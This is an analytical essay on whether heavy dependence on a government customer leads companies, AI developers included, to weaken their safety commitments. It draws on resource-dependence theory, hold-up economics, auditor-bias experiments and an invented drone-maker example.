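# Does Dependence on a Major Government Customer Compromise a Company's Safety Commitments?

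## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Some companies earn a large share of their income from one government agency. Many companies also have safety rules, which limit what they will build or sell in order to prevent harm. If a company's largest customer is a government agency that wants one of these rules removed, the company can refuse and risk losing the contract, or it can change the rule.

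Suppliers in spaceflight, police equipment and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence have faced a choice between keeping a safety commitment and keeping a major government customer. The suspicion is that they choose the customer for the money. Dubach, a commentator, argues that defence spending affects every company that receives it in the same way, with "the ethics arguments becoming less audible as the financial gravity increases". A single supplier that held firm would refute that claim. A more careful claim is that dependence makes a company more likely to weaken a safety rule than it would otherwise be. Individual counterexamples would not refute this version, but it takes much more evidence to establish.

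A major customer is a buyer whose loss would seriously damage the supplier. US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of revenue, but that threshold is only a convenient marker. Dependence is how much the supplier would lose if the customer left or turned against it, given how easily it could replace that customer. A company that makes 30% of its sales to one agency but has other buyers waiting may be less dependent than one that makes 12% of its sales to an agency and has no other buyers waiting. A company compromises a safety commitment when it weakens the commitment because refusing the customer would hurt the company, rather than because of new evidence about safety.

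### Kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a stated limit, adopted to prevent harm, on what a company will build, sell, certify or permit. There are four kinds, which fail in different ways.

A usage restriction is a clause in the terms of sale that forbids the customer from using the product in certain ways. For example, a camera maker might sell to the police on condition that they do not run face recognition on the footage. Only the contract prevents this use, since the cameras can supply the footage it needs. An agency that dislikes the restriction can ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the product for anything the law allows.

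Technical safeguards are part of the product. If a developer trains an AI model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, it will keep refusing them until someone changes the model, whatever the contract permits. Customers may object to these safeguards as much as to contract terms. A Pentagon memo directs the US Defense Department to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints", and the legal publication Lawfare interprets that phrase as also covering the safety systems inside the models. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies.

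The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for release, which are conditions a product must meet before the company ships it or continues developing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. No company got more than half marks for having a clear policy to halt development when its safeguards fell short. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its most serious threshold, while most of the others wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate".

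The remaining kind is a professional's power to refuse certification. If an engineer won't sign off on a launch, or an auditor won't approve the accounts, the work stops. Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, overruled its engineers, who had advised against launching Challenger in 1986. AI developers have little like this power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Anthropic had a dedicated officer whose duties included approving training and release, and that this officer shared the final decision with the chief executive. OpenAI's leadership could make decisions without the company's safety advisory group.

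The differences affect what evidence there is to find. One line in a contract that no outsider reads can remove a usage restriction. Removing a technical safeguard takes engineers, who will know that they did it. If a professional refuses to sign, managers can overrule them or find someone else who will, and either way there will probably be witnesses.

A company can also weaken a commitment without deleting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of AI safety frameworks and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what the company discloses, or what follows from a bad result. Google DeepMind, for example, set its threshold for models that speed up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating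 from historical rates". The commitment remains, but without the example figure and the dates it would be much harder to tell if the company had broken it.

### How a government differs from a private customer

A supermarket chain that buys most of a farm's milk can threaten to buy elsewhere. A government customer can make the same threat, and it can also regulate the farm and prosecute the farmer. In defence and intelligence work, it also issues the security clearances that a supplier's staff need to do the job.

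A government customer can sometimes compel supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. A bill before Congress would confine the power to declared emergencies and disasters. Most of the Act's authorities were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its text of a stopgap funding bill. The stopgap became law in early September and runs to December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The power to put federal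 orders first does not obviously include the power to make a company remove a safeguard from its product. Still, a supplier that knows the government might be able to force a sale has less reason to think its refusal will be final.

Governments can also shut a supplier out. A supply chain risk designation excludes a company's products from US defence systems on security grounds. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one in September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But public law restrains a government in ways that do not apply to a supermarket. A private buyer can usually drop a supplier for criticising it, whereas a federal judge in California had ruled that summer that the Pentagon acted illegally when it punished Anthropic for criticism.

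California's 2025 statute on advanced AI, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives their commitments some legal force. However, the statute is about catastrophic risk, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among the exclusions from that term. So if a developer commits to restricting what a federal agency lawfully does with its model, the statute seems to give that commitment no support, and it depends on the company's own willingness to keep it.

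In defence the government is often the only buyer, a situation economists call monopsony. The Aerospace Industries Association (1973), which had an interest in the point because it represented the suppliers, described the government as the sole buyer of much specialised output, with wide powers to dictate terms. *Defense Market(s)* (2025), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's research symposium, still treats the Defense Department as a monopsony firm. A company that sells general-purpose software is in a different position from one that makes torpedoes, so arguments about defence suppliers do not automatically apply to it.

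Finally, an elected government can claim a democratic mandate, so whether a supplier ought to give way to it is an open question. That question is separate from whether dependence makes the supplier give way.

### The five premises

The claim that dependence compromises safety is a chain of five smaller claims:

1. The company depends on the customer.
2. That dependence gives the customer power over the company's decisions.
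3. The customer wants the commitment weakened.
4. The company weakens the commitment for that reason.
5. The result is less safe.

Each premise can be false while the others are true, so an argument that needs all of them can be weaker than it looks, even if each is plausible. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

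A company can have a famous government contract without depending on it. Even a large contract can be a small share of a large company's revenue, and a company with other buyers can replace that revenue.

A company's dependence may also fail to give the customer power, because the customer can depend just as much on the company. In a report on competition among its suppliers, the Department of Defense warns that having one source, or only a few, for a defence need can put a mission at risk, and that leading firms may use their position to charge more. If the agency has nobody else to buy from, its threat to leave is not very convincing.

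The customer may want stricter safety rules, or have no view. Offices within an agency can also want opposite things, such as when one is responsible for the schedule and another for accidents. But a company can weaken its safety commitments without being asked. In an anticipatory concession, it drops a commitment, or never makes it, because it expects, perhaps wrongly, that the customer would object.

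The causal premise, that the company weakened the rule because of what it would lose by refusing, is probably the hardest to establish. Companies often weaken safety commitments for other reasons. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven AI developers and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (about 75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but the direction held when other models recoded a sample. If such changes are this common, a weakening that follows a government contract is not by itself much evidence that the contract caused it.

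Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI developer lowers its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Some frameworks explicitly allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a provision under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor released dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A company might therefore relax a rule because of a competitor at the same time as a government customer wants it relaxed.

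The harm premise can also fail, because a company may compromise its commitment without doing damage. The old rule may have been too strict, or the company may have loosened the published text but kept its internal practice. Refusing the customer might also send it to a supplier with worse safeguards.

### Telling a compromise from a justified revision

If a company changes a safety rule after learning something new about the danger the rule was meant to prevent, the change may be an ordinary correction. A finding that customers dislike the rule doesn't count, because it is evidence about sales and not about that danger.

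A more direct test is whether a small customer would have got the same change. This comes close to the definition of a compromise, because it keeps the request and the evidence fixed and varies only how much the company would lose by refusing. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but who else gets the change is indirect evidence. A company that finds its rule was too strict has reason to relax it for everyone, so an exemption for one large buyer needs some other explanation. That explanation may be unrelated to the buyer's size; for example, an army may have trained operators that a hobbyist does not.

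A change is also more reassuring if the people responsible for safety proposed it than if the sales department proposed it and the safety staff objected. This test works poorly where the same executives are responsible for both safety and sales. OpenAI's framework made its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that chief executives kept substantial discretion over release in most of the companies it examined.

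The timing of a rule change can support or undermine the company's explanation for it. A change made two days before a contract deadline looks worse than one made at a scheduled annual review. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a deadline can also prompt people to properly examine a rule they had neglected for years.

The last test is whether the company disclosed what it changed and why. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification. A dated justification lets outsiders compare the stated reason with what the company knew at the time, but it may cover only part of the revision. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3 of its framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cited this as an example of more transparent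 revision. Zhu found that the company's account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision.

Silence about a change is too common to prove a bad motive. Across the eight revisions for which the developer published some account, Zhu found that the account did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. The figure was 30% under a more generous standard that gives credit for naming the general class of change. Under the stricter standard, developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference could reflect concealment, or the people who write the summaries may be proud of the new rules and write about those.

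Disclosure is a particularly poor test when the customer is a military or intelligence agency. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers make redactions to protect national security in the documents they publish under SB 53. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as the security concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Usage restrictions may also appear only in a contract, which the public may never see.

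### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes search drones. Its software keeps a drone on the ground when the wind exceeds 40 km/h. A border agency, which accounts for 45% of Larkfield's sales, wants the limit raised to 55 km/h.

In June, Larkfield's engineers finish 300 test flights they had planned before the agency asked. They find no more crashes at 55 km/h than at 40. The head of flight safety approves the higher limit, Larkfield publishes the results, and a mountain-rescue club that owns two drones gets the new software on the same day as the agency. Larkfield has given a large customer what it wanted without compromising its safety commitments.

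Now suppose there were no test flights. In October the agency writes that it will not renew its contract in December unless the limit goes up. In November the chief executive overrules the head of flight safety and raises the limit on the agency's drones only. The rescue club asks for the same change, but Larkfield refuses, citing safety, and makes no public announcement. This is a compromise by every test. It would still be one if test flights the following spring showed that 55 km/h had been safe, because nobody at Larkfield knew that in November. The causal premise would still hold in that case, though the harm premise would fail.

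Real cases are more likely to fall somewhere in between. The agency might pay for the test flights, the flights might show a slight rise in crashes, and Larkfield might then raise the limit to 50 km/h for everyone, with the approval of its head of flight safety and a public notice. There is new evidence and the process looks sound, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Larkfield would have accepted the extra crashes if only the rescue club had asked. There would be little evidence apart from how Larkfield had answered similar requests from small customers.

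## How to measure a company's dependence on one customer

Larkfield, the invented drone maker, makes 45% of its sales to one border agency. This share of revenue suggests heavy dependence, and it is often the only figure an outsider can get. It doesn't show how much profit those sales bring, whether anyone else would buy the drones, or what harm the agency could do to the company besides leaving. Sociologists and economists worked out most of these missing factors between the 1960s and the 1980s, and also predicted how a dependent supplier would behave.

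### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of describing a person or group as simply powerful. X may dominate Y while taking orders from Z, so power belongs to a relationship. One party's dependence on another, in Emerson's definition, rises with how much it cares about the goals that the other can help it reach. It falls with how easily it can reach those goals elsewhere, once it has counted the cost of going elsewhere. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

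Pab = Dba

An agency's power over a business that supplies it equals the business's dependence on the agency. The business also has power over the agency, equal to the agency's dependence on it. The agency's power advantage is the first amount minus the second.

Power in this sense is a potential. An agency may have it for years, but nobody will see it until the agency asks for something the supplier doesn't want to give. Emerson doesn't limit power to one subject, so an agency whose power comes from its spending can use it to change a safety rule.

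Emerson thought a lopsided relationship would be unstable. The weaker party might go through what he called cost reduction, which means changing its values so that giving in hurts less. A supplier would come to believe that its safety rule had never been very important. The belief could be sincere, which would make a compromise hard to distinguish from an honest change of mind. Cost reduction leaves the imbalance in place, so the supplier is still exposed to the next demand. Four other changes would reduce the imbalance itself:

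- The supplier cares less about the revenue, perhaps because it accepts being a smaller company.
- The supplier finds other buyers.
- The agency comes to value the supplier more. Emerson thought the weaker party usually achieves this by giving the stronger one status, which costs little.
- The agency loses its other sources, for example because rival suppliers agree to refuse the same request.

Emerson did not say which of these would happen in a given case. He reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group if they cared more about it, and less if other groups would accept them. A corporation with a board and a sales department may not behave the same way.

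### Resource dependence theory

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar ideas to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. Organisations need money, materials and permissions that outsiders control, so their behaviour reflects those outsiders' wishes as well as their managers' plans. An organisation depends more on an outsider when the resource is more important, when the outsider has more discretion over it, or when there are fewer other sources.

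Pfeffer and Salancik divided a resource's importance into magnitude and criticality. A customer's share of revenue measures magnitude. Criticality is whether the organisation could keep operating without the resource. The two can differ greatly. A factory may spend 2% of its budget on electricity and still have to close without it.

They expected a supplier to comply most readily if the customer could see whether it had complied and the demand did not conflict with what other important groups wanted. An agency can read a contract to confirm that a usage restriction is gone, but it would have to test the product to confirm that a technical safeguard is gone. They also expected managers to try to reduce their company's dependence by diversifying, merging or lobbying.

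Resource dependence theory also covers politics inside the company. A diagram in Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* shows how outside conditions affect who holds power in an organisation, and how that power affects which executives it appoints or removes and what it does. If a company comes to rely on one agency, the people who manage that account may gain influence and eventually run the company. They might then relax a rule without the agency asking them to.

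Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, complained that resource dependence theory had become more a metaphor than a testable theory. They separated power imbalance, which is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, from mutual dependence, which is the sum. If a supplier's dependence on an agency is 8 out of 10 and the agency's dependence on the supplier is 2, the imbalance is 6. The imbalance is zero whether both score 8 or both score 2, but in the first case each could badly hurt the other, while in the second neither has much reason to care what the other wants.

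Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers, while power imbalance impeded them. Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain that both conditions give a firm a motive to absorb the partner that constrains it, but mutual dependence makes a weaker firm better able to overcome a stronger partner's resistance. A supplier cannot merge with the Defense Department, but this reasoning still seems to imply that a supplier in a lopsided relationship will want to escape it and often lack the means.

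### What a revenue share leaves out

Two customers with the same share of a company's revenue can account for very different amounts of its profit. For example, an agency that buys $15 million worth of goods from a company with $100 million in sales and $10 million in profit accounts for 15% of revenue. If the goods cost $13.5 million to make, the company loses $1.5 million when the agency leaves, or 15% of its profit. If the agency instead buys software that costs $3 million to supply, the company loses $12 million, which is more than its entire profit.

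A specialised investment also raises the cost of losing a customer. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in 1978, using a printing press as their example. A publisher pays the owner of the press $5,500 a day, and no other publisher would pay more than $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher could cut the payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner would still do better to accept than to switch to another publisher. Economists call this a hold-up, and it can happen even if the original price was fair, because the owner has already spent the money on the press.

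Klein, Crawford and Alchian were writing about price, but instead of demanding a $2,000 price cut, a customer could ask the supplier to drop a safety rule.

The economist Oliver Williamson listed several sources of this dependence: a plant's location, its equipment, what its staff have learned, and extra capacity built for one buyer. Defence suppliers also pay for security clearances and secure buildings, which a customer such as a supermarket would not pay extra for. Williamson pointed out that even when many suppliers compete for a contract, the winner and the customer may become locked in to each other. The customer is locked in because the losing bidders never acquired the equipment or the experience.

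Other buyers reduce the loss more if the company can find them quickly. A software company can offer the same product to a bank next week, but a shipyard with a half-built submarine can't find another buyer that soon.

Revenue figures can also hide the final customer. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market research firm, notes that developers can reach the company's Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that consultancies such as PwC include Claude in their work for clients. If a government agency uses Claude through one of these firms, Anthropic's accounts may show the firm as the customer. These intermediaries also sell to the government, so they have their own reasons to avoid offending it.

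### The 10% disclosure rule

Under the US accounting standard, a public company must disclose its revenue from each customer above the 10% threshold and which business segments made the sales. It need not name the customer or break down that revenue by segment. The Securities and Exchange Commission separately asks companies to describe material dependence on particular customers, including governments, but managers must judge what is material.

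The accounting standard treats the whole federal government as one customer. A company that reports 30% of its revenue from that customer might sell to forty agencies or rely on a single navy programme. But the standard treats each state, city or county government as a separate customer, so a company could sell only to local governments and have no major customer to report.

The accounting rule can also miss dependence within one division. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue has a division with $800 million in sales, including $720 million to one agency. If the agency buys nothing from the rest of the company, it provides 7.2% of total revenue, and the accounting rule does not require disclosure. But the division makes 90% of its sales to that agency. If the division's managers control the safety rule, they will worry about the 90%. The parent company could afford to lose the agency's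 business and might tell the managers to refuse the request if it knew about it.

### Why a government customer is costly to lose

Cohen and Li (2020), in *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability*, compared suppliers with major government customers to suppliers with major corporate customers. Profitability rose with the concentration of government customers and fell with the concentration of corporate ones. Cohen and Li's explanation is that government demand is more predictable than corporate demand, so a supplier gains more from investing in equipment or methods that suit a government customer.

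If this is right, a supplier that loses a government customer loses unusually good business and is left with equipment and staff that are worth less to anyone else. Steady demand encourages the specialised investments that expose a supplier to a hold-up. However, Cohen and Li studied profitability, not the pressure customers put on suppliers. Well-run companies may also be better at winning government work, which would explain some of the pattern.

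The result for corporate customers is less settled. A 2012 study by the accounting researcher Panos Patatoukas, summarised in strategy+business' *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers*, found that suppliers with a few big customers gained more from efficiency than they lost in bargaining power. Park (2014), in *Essays in Corporate Diversification*, found that customer concentration made profitable suppliers more efficient but younger, less profitable ones less efficient.

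Other evidence also suggests that government demand is steady. *Government as Customer of Last Resort* (2019) used the financial crisis of 2008–09 as a natural experiment. By 2009, federal contractors had 15% higher market values than similar firms, spent 18% more on capital investment and received 26% more bank credit. Bond investors seem to value the government's business too. *Customer concentration types and public debt contracts* (Na, 2020) found that companies with the US government as a major customer paid lower yields on their bonds and had higher bond ratings. But the ratings tended to be lower when a company relied too heavily on the government for sales. A supplier that falls out with the government might therefore lose sales and pay more to borrow.

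### Revenue shares at four companies

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, reported in its 2024 annual report that 73% of its $71 billion in sales went to the US government, including 65% to the Defense Department. Another 26% went to international customers, including foreign governments that buy weapons through the US government, so Washington probably has a hold over more than 73% of the company's sales. But the Defense Department also depends on Lockheed Martin, because it cannot buy an F-35 from anyone else.

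Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, earned 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments, including about 42% from the US government. Lockheed Martin gets a larger share of its revenue from the US government. The difference in their dependence is probably greater than the difference in their shares, because Palantir already sells similar software to businesses, while Lockheed has no private buyers for its fighter jets.

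Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, does most of its business with the police, though no customer reached 10% of its sales in 2024. It sells to thousands of separate agencies, and losing any one police department wouldn't hurt it much. But police departments want similar things. If most of them disliked one of Axon's safety rules, the company could lose sales across the country, so the size of its largest customer is the wrong measure of its dependence on the police.

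Anthropic says government agency contracts provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that the five largest together provided about 25%. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue. It could therefore lose more direct sales by enforcing those rules than by losing every government contract.

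The figure of less than 1% may partly reflect the dispute, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. It also doesn't measure the government's power over Anthropic's other sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors that the order and the supply chain risk designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions". According to Nolan's account of the prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

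A prospectus is meant to list everything that could go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence of how large the losses would be. But one interruption had already happened in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Whatever the department's motive, the episode shows that a government can stop a company's sales to everyone else even if it buys almost nothing itself. A cap on the share of revenue from one client would not address this kind of dependence.

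### When the government depends on the supplier

The Defense Department had also come to rely on Anthropic. In June 2026 it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models since their dispute began (Fortune, 2026). It said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which implies that it had been. The department was still in a public dispute with Anthropic and had reason to make the move sound easy, but by its own account up to a third of those workflows may still have been running on Anthropic's models about four months after the president's order.

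This is one of Emerson's balancing operations, in which the dependent party, here the government, looks for alternatives. Anthropic's importance to the department didn't prevent the dispute, which gave the department a reason to rely on Anthropic less. A supplier may therefore have leverage only until the customer can replace it. That could take months for software that has competitors, and many years for a fighter jet.

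SpaceX and the US government seem closer to high mutual dependence. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, Deccan Chronicle reports, and NASA has relied on the company's capsules to carry astronauts. Some evidence suggests that the stronger party in such a relationship should be careful about using its advantage. Piskorski and Casciaro proposed that when two parties need each other heavily, the more powerful one can take a larger share and still end up worse off, because the imbalance raises questions of fairness and the two sides trade less, leaving less to divide. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fitted this prediction.

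That evidence comes from profit-seeking companies. A government agency may care more about getting its way on a particular mission than about the long-run value of the relationship, and it has less reason to worry about a supplier refusing if the government can sometimes force the supplier to deliver. Mutual dependence probably gives a supplier some protection, but less than it would have against a private customer of the same size.

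## How dependence can lead a company to give way

When a large customer objects to a safety rule, the supplier has to guess whether the customer would leave over it, and weigh that risk against what it would lose by giving in. The more the supplier depends on the customer, the more it could lose by refusing. Dependence can also change who makes the decision and what they believe about the danger, and these effects are harder to see from outside the company.

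### A simple model

Suppose a customer asks a company to drop a safety commitment. The company refuses if:

C + V > p × L

C is the external cost to the company of conceding, such as lawsuits after an accident or lost sales to customers who liked the rule. V is the value the company itself puts on the commitment, roughly what it would pay to keep the rule if nobody else cared. The cost of refusing depends on p, the chance that refusing loses the customer, and L, the size of that loss.

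A hypothetical company has $1 billion in annual revenue and a 20% profit margin. It counts five years of lost profit, without discounting. It estimates a 50% chance that refusing would lose it the customer, and C and V total $200 million.

If the customer provides 40% of revenue, the company would lose $400 million in profit over five years and $100 million of specialised investment, so L is $500 million. If the customer provides 10%, the company would lose $100 million in profit and $25 million of specialised investment. In the third case below, the customer also provides 10% of revenue, but it is a government that can do $300 million of damage to the company's other business.

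| Invented case | L | p × L | C + V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of revenue | $500m | $250m | $200m | Concede |
| 10% of revenue | $125m | $62.5m | $200m | Refuse |
| 10% of revenue, plus harm to other business | $425m | $212.5m | $200m | Concede |

The second and third companies have the same sales to the customer and make opposite decisions.

Nobody outside a company can observe V, and most companies probably couldn't put a figure on it themselves, so the model is more useful for distinguishing a company's reasons than for predicting its decisions. C and V fall in an ordinary revision because the company has learned something new about the danger, whereas in a compromise the company gives way because of p and L. Dependence can make the two harder to tell apart by lowering the company's own estimate of C and V.

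### Open threats and expected ones

An open threat works by raising p. The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example in *The Art of Commitment*. In June 1945, French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy that France wanted to annex. Arguing achieved nothing, so President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The threat worked because the army had no other source of supplies.

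Schelling observes that landlords have learned to turn off the water and electricity rather than drag a tenant out. He also distinguishes threats that deter from threats that compel. To make someone act, you often have to start the punishment and continue it until they do, so you must be able to bear it too. An agency that needs a supplier's product would hurt itself by cancelling the contract, so it might hold back new orders or take months over an approval. Outsiders could find this hard to tell from ordinary bureaucratic delay.

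If a company gives way to an open threat, there will usually be evidence of it, such as a letter with a deadline or staff who remember the argument. The company will probably weaken its safety rule little further than the customer asked. It would probably also restore the rule if the customer lost its leverage, since nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

An anticipatory concession leaves much less evidence. Nobody makes a demand, and p is only the company's guess. Suppose the company in the first row of the table guesses 50% when the true chance of losing the customer is 10%. The expected loss from refusing is then $50 million, so it should have refused. But it won't discover this because it never refuses. It can go on overestimating the risk for years, whereas a company that wrongly expects its customer not to mind finds out as soon as the customer complains.

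The best places to look for anticipatory concessions are early drafts and internal proposals, where a restriction might appear and then be removed before any customer sees it. A researcher could also compare the rules of similar companies before and after some of them started bidding for government work. Even with both methods, the researcher could not distinguish a company that considered a restriction but never wrote it down from one that never considered it.

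An agency can encourage these concessions by publicly punishing just one supplier, which gives every other supplier reason to raise its estimate of p.

### Managers and their pay

So far we have treated the company as a single decision-maker, but C, V, p and L look different to different people inside it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, note that a large accounting firm may not need any particular client, while its partners' careers depend heavily on individual accounts. For the manager of a government account, losing the customer could mean losing a bonus or a job this year. An accident might happen six years later, when someone else has the job, and the company would bear most of the loss. So the manager may want to concede even when refusing would be better for the company as a whole.

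This matters more if the company promotes the people who run its largest account, as resource dependence theory suggests it will. They bring their contacts and probably a sincere sympathy for the customer's aims. Internal safety staff may not be able to stop them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on the Enron account.

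If a company's safety rules change because it promotes managers from the government account, the changes should follow appointments rather than the customer's demands. They may also last after the customer leaves, because those managers are still there. Personnel records would show whether a disproportionate share of executives came from that account, though the company might have promoted them because they had run its biggest business well.

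Pay can have a similar effect without any promotions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention to the tasks it rewards. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

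Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder working on someone's home. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or careful. The pay is:

w = αx + β

Here x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. They assume the builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and finds both tasks equally tiring. If α is zero, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. If α is above zero, only work on finishing early earns a bonus, so the builder spends all the time on that. They also assume the job is worthless if the builder takes no care. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who is happy to take financial risks.

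A company can count its sales every quarter but has no comparable measure of safety, because serious accidents are rare and a year without one may just be luck. If the same executive is responsible for both, a sales bonus will draw attention away from safety. The effect is weaker when effort on sales also makes safety work easier, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for a bonus is stronger when tasks are related in this way. Test flights might be an example, since they can both sell a drone and reveal its faults.

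They also found that an employer should give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A safety officer would then have a fixed salary and no sales targets. But somebody senior has to settle disagreements between the safety officer and the head of sales, and that person's pay is likely to depend on sales.

Bonuses can lead a company to give way on safety even if the customer isn't a government and the company doesn't depend on it. Dependence makes this worse because the renewal of one big contract can decide a whole year's bonuses. If pay is responsible, concessions should cluster before bonus dates, go to large private customers as well, and become rarer if the company changes how it pays people.

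### Motivated reasoning about risk

People may also come to believe that the customer's request is safe because they want it to be. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

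The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. But the pressure was very mild, since the clients were imaginary and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

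A second experiment tested whether people believed their own biased judgments. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of an invented company. Each agent estimated the company's value, knowing the client would never see the estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

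One result counts against the claim that dependence compromises safety. Some agents got a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains and some a chance of future business, but these differences in pay did not significantly affect their private estimates. Having a client was enough to bias them. If that holds in companies, an engineer assigned to a customer that provides 2% of revenue may be as biased as one whose customer provides 40%. However, the sums were only a few dollars and about 56 agents were divided among six groups, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. It also provides little evidence about what people do when their jobs are at stake.

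In the model, this kind of reasoning reduces C and V. The company with a 10% customer refused because $200 million was more than $62.5 million. If its staff persuade themselves that the danger is much smaller, and that C and V come to only $60 million, it will concede even though neither the threat nor the evidence has changed. This can happen when people stop asking whether anyone has shown that the product is safe and start asking whether anyone can prove that it isn't, as in Morton Thiokol's decision on Challenger.

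Who writes the first draft may also matter. The 2006 article by Moore and colleagues cites research in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. A customer could exploit this by sending the company a revised clause to sign. But in the experiment with auditors, some made their own valuation first and others judged the client's first, and the order made no significant difference.

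Internal emails will not reveal motivated reasoning, because the people writing them believe what they say. In hearings in 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission looked for a memo proving that an auditor had knowingly gone easy on a client. Moore and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, since an unconsciously biased auditor has no corrupt intent to write down. A better test would be to give the same safety data to engineers who don't know which customer wants the change, or whether any customer does. If they judge the risk to be higher than the engineers on the account did, the customer relationship has probably affected the account engineers' judgment.

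### Giving way in small steps

According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten rival parties by getting them to cut off pieces of themselves "like slices of salami". Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water sits on the bank with its feet in. Then it stands up, which puts no more of it in the water, and after a while it is wading. No single step seems to the parents worth a fight, and soon the child is swimming and they ask only that it stay in sight.

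Suppose the commitment is a wind limit like Larkfield's, and the agency wants to raise it by 15 km/h. The company with a 10% customer would refuse a single increase of that size, because C and V total $200 million and the expected loss from refusing is $62.5 million. But the agency could ask for five increases of 3 km/h instead. If each one costs the company $40 million, and refusing any of them carries the same 50% chance of losing the customer, the company will accept all five. It will then have given up $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $62.5 million.

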